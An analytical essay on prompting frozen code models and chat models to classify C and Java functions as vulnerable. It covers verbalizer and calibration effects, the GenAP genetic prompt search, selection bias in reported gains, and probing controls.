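log [score(safe, x) / score(vulnerable, x)] = b + e(x)

Here b is the average over all functions, which reflects the prompt's general leaning. The term e(x) is how far function x departs from that average, and it is the only part that can hold information about the function. If b is too large for any e(x) to offset, every verdict is "safe", however well e(x) ranks the functions. Changing a label word can change b a lot even if e(x) barely changes.

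Much of b comes from how common the words are. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described this effect, which it called common token bias, in GPT-3, a large general language model that generates text from left to right. GPT-3 was more likely to give answers that are frequent in its training text. It was also biased towards the answer that occurs most often among the examples in a prompt, and towards the answer that occurs last. Feng's prompts contain no solved examples, so only common token bias can apply.

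"Indefective" is a very rare word, though, much rarer than "clean". Based on word frequency alone, putting it among the words for safe code should have lowered the score for "safe" and pushed the model towards "vulnerable". The accuracies suggest that it pushed the model towards "safe" instead.

The likely explanation lies in the software. Feng and colleagues built their prompts with OpenPrompt, a library that handles templates and verbalizers. Unless the user chooses otherwise, its standard verbalizer works like this:

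1. It looks up the model's raw score for each label word at the gap.
2. If the tokenizer splits a label word into several pieces, it uses the score of the first piece and ignores the others.
3. It turns the scores of all the listed words into probabilities that sum to one and takes their logarithms.
4. It averages the logarithms within each class and chooses the class with the higher average.

The second step matters for "indefective", which is too rare to have its own token. Its first piece will be something like "ind" or "indef", depending on the tokenizer's vocabulary. Many other words begin with the same letters, such as "independent", "indefinite" and, in code, "index". The software counts the fragment's score as evidence that the function is safe, even when the model is predicting one of those other words. A fragment that many words share can easily outscore "clean".

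The table partly supports this explanation. The swap leaves the other three label words unchanged, so a verdict can change from "vulnerable" to "safe" only where the new word scores higher than "clean". If the constant-answer reading is right, that happened on at least four functions in five. It is hard to believe that CodeBERT really gave the whole word "indefective" a higher probability than "clean" after that many C functions. Feng and colleagues don't report which setting they used or how the word was split, so the explanation is only probable.

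OpenPrompt's two other settings for split words take the average or the highest of the pieces' scores. Neither gives the probability of the complete word, because that would require a separate gap for each piece, and OpenPrompt scores all the pieces at one gap.

The fourth step also averages logarithms, which amounts to multiplying probabilities, so one improbable word can make its class lose. For the earlier invented function without a bounds check, the model gave "bad" 0.020, "defective" 0.001, "perfect" 0.012 and "clean" 0.006. Adding the probabilities classified the function as vulnerable, by 0.021 to 0.018, but multiplying them classifies it as safe, by 0.000072 to 0.000020, because "defective" is so unlikely. A tester who adds a rare synonym to strengthen a class may therefore weaken it.

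It is also unclear which of CodeBERT's two versions the study used. The standard version was trained on both of CodeBERT's training tasks, and Feng and colleagues (2020) offer it for extracting features from code. The other, which they used for their own gap-filling tests, was trained only to restore masked words. The project's instructions, of which Ecosyste.ms keeps a copy, describe the standard version as "not suitable for mask prediction task" and recommend the other for that purpose.

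Filling a gap with a label word is mask prediction, but the 2024 paper doesn't make clear whether it used the standard version of CodeBERT or the masked-word version. If it used the standard version, the layer that turns the model's internal state into word probabilities may never have been properly trained, or may have consisted of random numbers like the baseline's classifier. The preference for "indefective" over "clean" would then come from that layer and have little to do with English or C. A tester can check this in a minute by running the example line from Microsoft's page for the masked-word version, `if (x is not None) [Z] (x>1)`. The model should fill the gap with "and" at a probability of about 60%.

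### Calibration

A prompt can bias a model's answers and so obscure its ability. The method Zhao and colleagues call contextual calibration measures this bias and tries to remove it. They replace the real text in the template with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and record the probability of each answer. An unbiased model would give each answer the same probability. In one of their examples, where the prompt contained one negative and one positive film review, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive.

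The correction divides each answer's probability by its probability for the blank input:

corrected score(c, x) = p(c | x) / p(c | blank input)

The probabilities on the right are first rescaled so that those of the permitted answers sum to one. The prediction is the class with the larger corrected score.

Suppose that a frozen model gives the following probabilities (again invented):

| Input | Vulnerable | Safe | Corrected vulnerable | Corrected safe |
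|---|---|---|---|---|
| N/A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Function A | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Function B | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.04 |

The correction changes A's label from safe to vulnerable and leaves B labelled safe. In effect, the tester has lowered the cut-off for flagging a function from a "vulnerable" probability of 0.50 to 0.20.

Zhao and colleagues report that their method raises the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points and reduces variation between prompts. The method needs no labelled data.

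Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) arrived at a similar formula from a different problem, which they describe in *Surface Form Competition*. A model spreads its probability over all the ways of expressing an answer, including those that the tester doesn't accept. A model that finds a function faulty might divide its probability among "bad", "buggy", "broken" and "wrong", and the tester who reads only "bad" sees a fraction of it. They propose to score each answer by how much the input raises its probability:

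score(y, x) = p(y | x, domain text) / p(y | domain text)

The domain text is a short phrase that introduces the answer. For Devign it could be "The code is", and each label word would be scored after this phrase, first with the function and then without it. A common word like "good" then gets no credit for being likely after the phrase whatever the function is. On a range of multiple-choice tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3, this rule beat both uncorrected scoring and the method of Zhao and colleagues.

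OpenPrompt includes a correction of this kind, but the user has to supply the reference probabilities. Feng and colleagues do not mention calibrating their hand-written prompts.

With two classes, calibration would have multiplied the ratio of the two scores by the same number for every function (by 4 in the example above). This would have removed b without changing the order of the functions, so AUROC, which depends only on that order, would have stayed the same. The same holds for OpenPrompt's averaged logarithms, even if each label word gets its own correction. Calibration can therefore only reveal a ranking that a strong leaning toward one class had hidden.

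Calibration could also have made the reported results look worse. A well-centred model flags about half of the functions, so on the Devign test split it would need a discrimination of about 8 points to match the accuracy of always answering "safe". Someone who chose between prompts by accuracy alone might reject a calibrated prompt with weak but real discrimination and keep an uncalibrated one with none.

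### Where calibration falls short

The correction depends on the choice of blank input. In the example above, if an empty function had given 0.30 and 0.70 instead of 0.20 and 0.80, both functions would still have been classified as safe. Zhao and colleagues average over several blank inputs to reduce this dependence. But "N/A" is not much like a C function, and a model's leaning after three characters may differ from its leaning after 400 tokens of code.

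In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found a bias of this sort, in which the general vocabulary of a field can push a model towards one answer, whatever the individual text means. On many tasks this bias kept models at chance level, and earlier calibration methods didn't remove it. Fei, Hou and colleagues replaced the blank input used for calibration with random words from the task's own texts, which improved F1 by up to 37 points with GPT-J and GPT-3. For Devign, the equivalent would be random tokens from C functions. This seems worth trying with CodeBERT, because anything that looks like C might make "bad" or "perfect" more likely, whether or not the code is sound.

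*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) estimates the leaning from the model's average probabilities over a batch of real inputs rather than artificial ones. This worked better than earlier methods on more than ten tasks. It is less suitable when the classes are very unequal, because centring the scores on the average function tends to make the model flag a large share of all functions. That does little harm on Devign, where 46% of functions are vulnerable, but in ordinary software, where nearly all code is harmless, it would produce mostly false alarms. For such software, the tester has to set the cut-off from an estimate of how common vulnerabilities are, or from labelled examples.

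Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, examined ten language models on 279 classification tasks and found substantial label bias even after attempts to remove it. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) challenged Holtzman's account of why correction is needed. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, they found that getting a model to put more of its probability on the permitted words does not always make it more accurate.

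None of these studies tested CodeBERT on Devign. The nearest evidence comes from fine-tuned code models, and some of it uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean that a model that is 80% confident should be right 80% of the time. Rathnasuriya and Yang fine-tuned seven code models, including CodeBERT, and adjusted their confidence with three standard methods. The adjusted figures often matched the models' real success rates better, but they did not consistently help in deciding which verdicts to accept and which to pass to a human expert. Like the division above, these methods stretch or shift the scale of the scores and largely keep their order, so they won't fix the problem if a model is more confident about some of its errors than about its correct answers.

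Even a fine-tuned model can give the same answer for every input. *JavaVulBench* (2026) fine-tuned CodeBERT to find vulnerabilities in Java and tested it on projects outside its training data. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the model classified every function as safe, so its recall and F1 were zero. The benchmark therefore also reports a measure based on how the model ranks the functions, which is still informative when the cut-off fails. Feng's experiment would also need a ranking measure, such as AUROC. If "clean" and "indefective" gave about the same AUROC, the choice of word had moved only the cut-off. A clear difference would mean that it had changed how the model ranks the functions.

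## A genetic search for better prompts, 2024

Having measured how much a frozen model's score depends on the wording, Feng and colleagues wrote a program to choose the wording. GenAP (Genetic Auto Prompt) is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of prompts, scores them, recombines and alters the better ones, and repeats. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works where nobody outside a company can see the weights. (Genetic search has outlasted these small models: Tony, Pintor and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete prompt optimization using genetic algorithm for secure Python code generation*, applied it to models that write code.)

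GenAP stores each prompt in four parts. Str1 is the template text before the function, and Str2 is the template text after it. The other two parts hold the label words for "vulnerable" and for "safe". A part can contain any number of words, so the program can exchange parts between prompts of different lengths.

The search draws new words from two pools, one for templates and one for label words. Feng and colleagues filled the template pool with random words from CodeBERT's vocabulary, and the label-word pool with words they found by searching for descriptions of good and bad programs. The first population can consist of random combinations, prompts written by the user, or both.

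Each generation then goes as follows:

1. GenAP scores all 20 prompts on a set of labelled functions.
2. It picks parents according to their scores and makes new prompts from them, with a crossover probability of 0.9 and a mutation probability of 0.4.
3. It chooses 20 prompts from the old and new ones together, and these form the next generation.

A *crossover* exchanges material between two prompts. GenAP has three types, which it uses equally often:

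- swap the Str1 of the two prompts, or their Str2
- swap their label words for "vulnerable", or those for "safe"
- swap the whole templates

A *mutation* alters a single prompt. There are five types, again equally likely:

- remove some words from the template and add them to the pool as one phrase
- insert a word or phrase from the pool into the template
- rearrange Str1, Str2, the function and the gap
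- remove a label word
- add a label word from the pool

Templates have at most five words, to keep the comparison with hand-written prompts fair. Most of the other settings come from an earlier genetic algorithm for designing image-recognition networks, but Feng and colleagues raised the mutation probability from 0.2 to 0.4. At 0.2, a search that started from a manual prompt converged after about six generations and produced near-copies of that prompt. The search hardly converged at 0.8 and resembled random search.

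Here is one generation with a population of two, using the paper's own example prompts and invented scores out of 2,732:

| Prompt | Template | Words for vulnerable | Words for safe | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | This [X] is [Z] | buggy | good | 1,479 |
| Parent B | The code [X] works [Z] | defective, bad | great | 1,253 |
| Child A | This is [X] [Z] | defective, bad | good | 1,486 |
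| Child B | The code [X] works [Z] | buggy | great, clean | 1,390 |

The crossover exchanged the parents' label words for the "vulnerable" class. One mutation then rearranged child A's template, and another added the label word "clean" to child B. Child A and parent A had the highest scores and went on to the next generation.

On Devign, the search can gain the first eight points just by switching the model from one constant answer to the other. To gain more, it has to get the model to give different answers for different functions.

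### The results

Feng and colleagues compared GenAP with four automatic methods from natural language processing. A *soft prompt* replaces the template's words with trained virtual tokens, and a *soft verbalizer* replaces the label words with trained numbers. The *knowledgeable verbalizer* collects more label words from outside knowledge bases and uses the model to filter them. *GrIPS* edits a manual prompt with help from a second language model.

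| Method | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 45.86% | 51.83% |
| Best manual prompt | 54.10% | 54.14% |
| Soft prompt | 54.14% | 53.88% |
| Soft verbalizer | 55.05% | 44.84% |
| Knowledgeable verbalizer | 52.93% | 49.12% |
| GrIPS | 54.10% | 53.92% |
| GrIPS and knowledgeable verbalizer | 51.93% | 44.22% |
| Soft prompt and soft verbalizer | 55.93% | 51.24% |
| GenAP, no manual starting prompt | 55.31% | 54.87% |
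| GenAP, with manual starting prompts | 56.19% | not reported |

GenAP scores highest on both models. The abstract reports a 2.13% lead on defect prediction, which is the difference in percentage points between GenAP and the average of the manual prompt and the four single methods on CodeBERT. Its lead over the next-best method, the soft prompt combined with the soft verbalizer, is 0.26 points, or seven functions. When neither method starts from a manual prompt, that combination scores 55.16% and GenAP leads by four functions. Differences this small don't show which method is better, particularly as all the results come from one random seed and a genetic search with another seed would have tried other prompts.

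On the writing tasks, GenAP's prompts beat having no prompt by between 0.05 and 0.35 BLEU.

Feng and colleagues also removed the operators one at a time, and every removal lowered CodeBERT's score. Removing the mutation that rearranges the template, or either of the two that change label words, brought the score close to the 45.86% that CodeBERT gets with no prompt. They conclude that word order and label words matter most. But CodeBERT would score 54% by answering "safe" every time, so a score near 46% means that the search had not found even a prompt that makes it do that. Much of these operators' contribution may therefore come from switching CodeBERT from one constant answer to the other.

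### Fifty-six functions

GenAP's best prompt scores 56.19%, getting 1,535 functions right. Going by the paper's scores, giving the same answer for every function would get at most 1,479 right, so the gain that needs explaining is 56 functions, or about two percentage points.

This result differs in kind from those of the hand-written prompts, all of which were compatible with zero discrimination. A model can beat the better constant answer only by flagging a larger share of the vulnerable functions than of the safe ones. With 1,535 correct answers on this test set, discrimination must be between 4.5 and 19.1 points. The effect is still small. The fine-tuned CodeBERT that Hort and colleagues list at 62.08% beats the constant answer by about eight points, four times the margin here. And since Ding and colleagues could confirm only 24% of the "vulnerable" labels they checked, even a real gain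 is mostly a gain in predicting labels rather than actual vulnerabilities.

Whether the gain would carry over to new functions depends on which functions the search used for scoring. Feng and colleagues give the sizes of the training, validation and test splits, but in describing the algorithm they say only that GenAP takes "an evaluation dataset". They have posted only one version of the preprint, dated 20 March 2024, so there is no revision that clarifies this.

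If GenAP chose its prompt on the validation split and then scored it once on the test split, the 56 functions are a fair estimate. If it chose on the test split, the score is biased upwards. (There is a third possibility, that the 56.19% is itself a validation score. It would then be slightly *worse* than always answering "safe", which gets 56.6% on that split. The paper's other scores fit the test split, so this is unlikely.)

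The bias arises because every measured score is partly luck, so the prompt with the highest score is likely to have been lucky. Suppose GenAP tested 420 prompts, a starting population of 20 plus 20 new ones in each of 20 generations, and all were equally good. Chance would still spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. The highest of 420 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about three standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt's score would overstate its true performance by about 2.8 points.

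Real prompts differ in quality, which makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the expected overstatement when the comparison uses fresh data:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are scores (3.0 for 420). If half of the variance were real, σ would be about 1.35 points and the winner's score would be 2.0 points too high. The same paper also analyzes a search that accepts any change that appears to help. If a change really lowers accuracy by one point and is measured with an error of one point, the search accepts it about one time in six. When accepted, the change appears on average to raise accuracy by half a point.

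*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that overfitting can occur even with a frozen model, because it comes from choosing among prompts and doesn't involve the weights. The guide recommends using 10–20% of the labelled data to develop prompts freely, 40–60% to compare a fixed list of candidates, and the remaining 20–30% to score the best one.

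Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect with two search methods and eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. When they picked the winning prompt on one half of the evaluation questions and scored it on the other half, the average score was between 0.2 and 1.8 points lower than when they picked and scored on the same questions. For comparison, GenAP's whole gain is 2.05 points. Not all of the drop is bias, because choosing on half the data also produces slightly worse choices.

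### Whether luck is enough

The figure of 2.8 points is too pessimistic for GenAP because it rests on the assumption that different prompts make independent errors. Two prompts that nearly always answer "safe" get nearly the same score on any test set, since chance can separate their scores only on the few examples where their answers differ.

So start with a model that answers "safe" for all 2,732 functions and gets 1,479 right. Now pick n functions at random and change their verdicts to "vulnerable". A change gains one correct answer if the function's label is "vulnerable", which is true of 1,253 functions, and loses one if the label is "safe". On average each change costs 226/2,732, or 0.083, correct answers. To finish 56 ahead, luck must make up this expected loss as well, so the result lies

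z = (56 + 0.083n) / √(0.993 × n × (1 − n/2,732))

standard deviations above expectation.

| Verdicts changed | Expected change in correct answers | Standard deviation | Deviations needed for +56 | Discrimination at +56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | 9.8 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 200 | −17 | 13.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 450 | −37 | 19.3 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | −83 | 25.1 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| 1,366 | −113 | 26.0 | 6.5 | 12.5 |

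A random prompt is most likely to reach +56 if it changes about 450 verdicts, but even then +56 is 4.8 standard deviations above the expected result. The chance that a single random prompt reaches it is less than one in a million, and the chance that at least one of 420 does is at most about 1 in 3,000.

The other GenAP results are much weaker. A gain of g functions requires at least 2√(g(g + 226)/2,713) standard deviations. The 55.31% that GenAP reached without a manual starting prompt is a gain of 32 functions and requires 3.5 standard deviations, which the best of 420 random prompts could reach by chance with a probability of up to 10%. The 54.87% on CodeT5+ is a gain of 20 functions and requires only 2.7, less than one would expect the best of 420 to reach by chance. If GenAP chose its prompts on the test functions, chance alone could explain the CodeT5+ result.

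These probabilities assume a fixed list of prompts, but a genetic search builds new prompts from the luckiest old ones. If a small edit kept most of the parent's verdicts that were correct by luck and added a few more, luck could accumulate over the generations. It is hard to say how much this happened, because it requires edits with small effects, and replacing the one word "clean" with "indefective" seems to have changed at least four in five verdicts. The 56.19% probably reflects some weak signal, whichever split the search used.

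A result at the bottom of the table supports the same conclusion. CodeT5+ with GrIPS and the knowledgeable verbalizer scores 44.22%, which is 45 fewer correct functions than the worse of the two constant answers (giving the same label to every function). A shortfall of 45 is as unlikely to arise by chance as a gain of 45 (at least 4.2 standard deviations), and a method that looks for high scores is unlikely to have selected it. Swapping the two answers would give 55.78% accuracy, better than GenAP's on the same model, so the outputs do correlate with the labels, but in the opposite direction from the one the label words assume.

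That something may have little to do with security. An obvious candidate is function length, which the model could pick up without understanding the code. Longer functions contain more code for developers to fix, so Devign's vulnerable functions may well be longer on average. Feng and colleagues noticed that their better prompts tend to put all the words first, then the function, then the gap. In that order, a longer function puts the gap later in the input, up to the 512-token limit, and CodeBERT receives the position of every token. If "bad" becomes a little more likely relative to "good" at later positions, the prompt will flag long functions.

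This is a guess, and the hand-written templates also put the gap after the function. A tester could easily check it by choosing a length threshold on the training split, flagging every longer function in the test split, and seeing whether this rule also gains 56 functions. A similar test would work for other shortcuts, such as telling QEMU code from FFmpeg code if one project has more "vulnerable" labels than the other.

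### Winning prompts that make no sense

Some of the prompts GenAP selected are gibberish. The paper's examples include "[X] proximity [Z]", "ude layered sponsoring [X] [Z]" for writing comments, and "IST [X] sofa Class [Z]" for translating C# into Java. Feng and colleagues compare programming languages and natural language to Chinese and English, and suggest that a sentence that is clear to people may confuse a code model.

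A simpler explanation is that the template pool consisted of random vocabulary words, so the search could produce only gibberish, apart from whatever the manual starting prompts contributed. The result shows that a prompt didn't need to be meaningful to get the winning score, but not that gibberish suits code models better. The margins over the best sensible prompts were only 0.06 BLEU for comments and 0.03 for translation. The paper's two case studies, in which the odd prompt gives a better comment and a more exact translation, cover one example each.

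The finding also holds outside code. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023; not the Lu of CodeXGLUE) replaced the separator, the short text between an input and the model's answer (normally something like "Answer:"), with random tokens. They drew 160 random strings, scored each on 64 labelled examples, and tested the best one on separate data. Across nine text classification tasks and eight models, the random strings gave a 10% relative improvement over human-written separators and came within 1% of methods in which a language model proposes the candidates. With GPT-2 Large, average accuracy was 50.5% for "Answer:", 62.0% for one of those methods and 62.3% for the best random string.

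Selection bias doesn't explain this, since the test data were separate. Trying 160 strings and keeping the best works, and how the strings are produced matters less. GenAP lacks a similar comparison with the best of 420 random prompts from the same two pools, so nobody can tell whether crossover and mutation contributed anything beyond the number of attempts.

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested more directly whether a template's meaning matters. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote over 30 templates, some with a proper instruction ("Are we justified in saying that…"), some with a misleading one ("is this a sports news?"), and some with an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes. They trained models on between 4 and 256 examples with each template. The irrelevant templates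 worked as well as the proper instructions for every model they tried. Misleading templates did worse in some models, and templates with no words usually did much worse.

The label words had a larger effect than the templates. With 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's median accuracy by 22 points. A misleading template with "yes" and "no" often beat a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog". These results give some support to Feng and colleagues' impression that the verbalizer matters more than the template, although Webson and Pavlick mostly trained their models rather than keeping them frozen.

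Results for models not trained on the task are mixed. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on hundreds of instructions for other tasks, did better with proper instructions than with any other kind. But it scored 78% with a good instruction and also with a template that put the question "Is that grammatically correct?" between the two sentences. If it had judged grammar, it would have scored 52.7%, because all the sentences were grammatical.

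Models without such instruction training, including GPT-3, stayed close to chance with every template when given no examples. Webson and Pavlick caution that if a model can't do the task, equal scores with sensible and senseless prompts don't show whether it processes the meaning of either. The same problem applies to frozen CodeBERT on Devign. "Proximity" may do as well as "The code is" either because CodeBERT doesn't process the templates' meaning, or because it has learned almost nothing about vulnerabilities that a meaningful template could bring out.

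### Whether a search reveals ability or adds it

GenAP used labelled functions to find its prompt, so some of the 56 functions could reflect what the search learned from the labels rather than what CodeBERT learned in pretraining. Researchers had already debated this issue for prompts used to retrieve facts from language models.

The facts came from LAMA, a test in which a model such as BERT (the predecessor of RoBERTa) completes sentences like "Dante was born in [Z]". With hand-written prompts, BERT got 31.1% right. LAMA's creators called this a lower bound on what BERT had learned, since better prompts might bring out more. Others then searched for better prompts using training facts that didn't overlap the test. AutoPrompt, which searches for individual words, reached 42.2%. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, introduced OptiPrompt, which trains virtual tokens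 while BERT stays frozen and reached 48.6%.

Zhong and colleagues found that the training facts help predict the test answers, which weakens the case for reading these scores as knowledge. That case assumes that facts about different people are independent, so learning where Dante was born shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born. But 60% of the native languages in the test are French, and 72% of the continents are Antarctica. A program that always gives the most common training answer gets 17.3% right without any language model. One that also uses the words in the subject's name gets 24.6%, for example by learning that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

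They then ran the searches on a BERT model with random weights. This model has no learned knowledge, so any correct answers must come from the search. On a slightly reduced test set, OptiPrompt scored 19.9% with the random model and 50.8% with the original BERT. AutoPrompt scored 0.0% and 44.6%, respectively.

Prompts made of ordinary words can also steer a model toward a common answer, despite AutoPrompt's zero on the random network. A pretrained network is much easier to steer with words than a random one. On the real BERT, AutoPrompt found prompts for six relations that produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. One of them, "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [Z]", made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. Even changing "has the position of [Z]" to "has the position of a [Z]" raised the share of bishops among BERT's answers from 9.5% to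 50.9%, when the true share was 27.3%. The word "indefective" seems to have had the same kind of effect on CodeBERT.

To separate the two sources, Zhong and colleagues split the test facts into easy and hard ones. A fact was easy if a simple statistical model or a BERT with randomised parts could get it right after training on the training facts, and hard otherwise.

| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
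|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Nearly all of AutoPrompt's improvement is on the easy facts. OptiPrompt also gains 8.7 points on the hard ones, so it probably both learns from the training data and brings out facts that the hand-written prompts missed. The split isn't perfect, because BERT may well already store some of the easy facts, and some of the hard ones may follow patterns that the simple models didn't detect.

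*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) is more critical of the prompt searches. It examines the answers a prompt produces without a subject, and finds that a prompt scores better the more closely the distribution of these answers matches that of the correct answers in the test. It concludes that the searches had optimised the fit between prompt and dataset, not the retrieval of facts. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) later looked for ways to reduce this bias in the manual, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt prompts. The 2021 conclusion seems to be only part of the explanation, since a better fit alone doesn't easily account for OptiPrompt's gain on the hard facts, but it applies well to the hand-written prompts on Devign.

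Control models have their own difficulties, because a random network still gives different outputs for different inputs. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) surveys the related practice of training small classifiers on a model's internal states, and notes that even random features carry a good deal of usable information. A CodeBERT with random weights could easily preserve the length of a function, for example. It is a useful control here because it shows how much of a score needs no pretraining. Another kind of control keeps the model and randomises the task, for instance by giving each word an arbitrary label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such a task is a poor stand-in for a natural one because its best solution is pure memorisation.

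How much a search can add depends on how much information it can store. An OptiPrompt prompt with five vectors of 768 numbers each has 3,840 adjustable numbers. Picking one prompt from a fixed list of 420 conveys less than nine bits of information about the labels (log₂ 420 ≈ 8.7). GenAP can absorb somewhat more, because its later prompts depend on earlier scores, but a few words can't hold a theory of what makes code vulnerable. The distinctions must come from CodeBERT's response to the functions, and the search determines which of them count as "vulnerable". In that limited sense, GenAP reveals distinctions that CodeBERT already made, but Feng and colleagues ran no control that could show whether they came from pretraining.

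A simple experiment would be to run GenAP unchanged on a CodeBERT with random weights. The baseline would be 54%, whereas LAMA's is zero, because even a random model can score 54% by always giving the same answer. If the search again reached 56% on functions it hadn't used for scoring, the gain would not come from what CodeBERT learned from code. If it stopped at 54%, the next step would be to copy the split into easy and hard facts and test whether GenAP's prompt still separates the classes among functions of similar length.

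## Chat models asked whether code is vulnerable, 2025 to 2026

CodeBERT could answer only by filling a gap in a prompt. A chat model takes a question in plain English and writes a reply of any length, so the tester no longer needs a list of label words. Instead of a verbalizer, the tester chooses the wording of the question and a rule for turning the reply into a verdict. A "yes" means the code is vulnerable if the question was "Is the following code open to vulnerabilities?", but not vulnerable if it was "Is the following code free from vulnerabilities?". Many replies contain neither a yes nor a no.

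Hinrichs, Iannone and Scandariato (2025), in *Beyond prompting*, tested 40 prompts on two frozen chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2. The test set contained 77 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) with a known vulnerability, and the same methods after developers had fixed them. They used only fixes that changed a single method, which excludes harmless methods changed in the same fix as a vulnerable one. Devign labels such harmless functions as vulnerable.

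The researchers wrote ten requests with the same meaning, such as "Do vulnerabilities exist in the following code?", "Could the code below be vulnerable?" and "Check the code below for any vulnerabilities". They then inverted each one to ask whether the code was free of vulnerabilities. They gave the models all 20 requests in both a direct and a step-by-step prompt. The direct prompt asked for an answer. The step-by-step prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", and after the model had written out its reasoning, a follow-up asked it to complete the sentence "Therefore, the number of vulnerabilities is". With 154 methods, two models and ten repeats of each combination, this produced 123,200 replies.

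### From a reply to a verdict

Hinrichs and colleagues could have demanded a one-word reply, but they suspected that this would hamper the models' reasoning. One of them read the replies instead, with software that recognised repeated text, which took 350 hours. The rules were:

- "Vulnerable" if the reply points to a security problem, even if it only says that the code "might" have one.
- "Not vulnerable" if the reply reports no problem, even if it recommends a closer look.
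- "No answer" if the reply doesn't choose, or makes no sense.

A second researcher independently labelled 400 of the replies. The two researchers' agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

These rules for interpreting replies can bias the results just as label words can. A model that habitually writes "this might be vulnerable to…" is counted as flagging nearly all code as vulnerable. If only definite statements counted, recall and the false positive rate would both fall, even though the replies would be the same.

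Replies without a verdict are a bigger problem. GPT-3.5 gave no verdict on about 5% of the methods. Llama-2 gave none on 25% with direct prompts and on 62% with step-by-step prompts. Hinrichs and colleagues left these replies out when they calculated F1. The extreme case is the clumsy request "Evaluate the code below for the freedom of vulnerabilities", to which Llama-2 gave a verdict on only 19 of the 154 methods. Its score depends almost entirely on what one does with the other 135:

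| Treatment of the 135 replies | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90.0% | 77.8% | 0.69 |
| Count them as "vulnerable" | 98.7% | 97.4% | 0.67 |
| Count them as "not vulnerable" | 11.7% | 9.1% | 0.19 |
| Count them all as errors | 11.7% | 97.4% | 0.11 |

The F1 of 0.69 is the highest either model reached with a direct prompt. For practical use, Hinrichs and colleagues suggest treating ambiguous replies as "not vulnerable", which would make this score one of the lowest.

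### A constant answer scores 0.67

Across both models, F1 ranged from 0.53 to 0.69 with direct prompts and from 0.35 to 0.72 with step-by-step ones. Hinrichs and colleagues conclude that "words actually carry weight". But half of the methods are vulnerable, so a program that always answers "vulnerable" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

GPT-3.5 beat this score with three of the 40 prompts, each time by less than 0.02. The best result in the study, 0.72, came from Llama-2 with a prompt for which it gave a verdict on only 39 methods. Of those, 23 were vulnerable, so flagging all 39 would have scored higher, at 0.74.

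The published counts also allow a calculation of discrimination. These are five of GPT-3.5's direct prompts, the last two of them inverted:

| Request | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do vulnerabilities exist in the following code? | 98.6% | 90.4% | 0.68 | 8.2 |
| Evaluate the code below for potential vulnerabilities | 88.2% | 94.4% | 0.64 | −6.3 |
| Does the code below contain vulnerabilities? | 63.4% | 56.3% | 0.58 | 7.0 |
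| Does the code below have no vulnerabilities? | 89.0% | 81.3% | 0.65 | 7.7 |
| Check the code below if no vulnerabilities are present | 59.7% | 47.9% | 0.58 | 11.8 |

GPT-3.5 flagged 95% of the methods when asked "Do vulnerabilities exist in the following code?" and 60% when asked "Does the code below contain vulnerabilities?", though the two questions seem to mean the same thing. F1 differed by 0.10, but the model distinguished vulnerable from safe methods about equally well with both prompts. The wording changed how readily the model flagged code, and flagging more code raises F1 here, as it did on Devign.

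This also affects the study's conclusion about inverted requests. Hinrichs and colleagues found that they generally made GPT-3.5 worse, and advise against using them without careful checks. With direct prompts, inversion lowered the average F1 from 0.64 to 0.62, but average discrimination rose from 0.7 to 4.9 points. The rise is weak evidence of an improvement, since a single discrimination figure has a standard error of roughly four to eight points here and all the prompts were tested on the same methods. Still, these results give no reason to think that inversion made the model worse at telling the two classes apart.

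The wording of the last question can have the same effect. Hinrichs and colleagues also kept GPT-3.5's step-by-step request fixed and varied only the follow-up question. "Is the code vulnerable?" gave a recall of 71% and a false positive rate of 67%, while "Can you find a vulnerability?" raised both to 96%. F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.66, but discrimination fell from about 5 points to zero.

Two prompts can also produce similar totals but different verdicts on many methods. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-3.5 gave opposite verdicts on 42 of the 154 methods when asked "Does the code below contain vulnerabilities?" and the inverted form of that question. Repeating a prompt did not settle such cases. Llama-2 gave the same reply all ten times, and using GPT-3.5's majority verdict instead of its first changed F1 by between +0.02 and -0.07.

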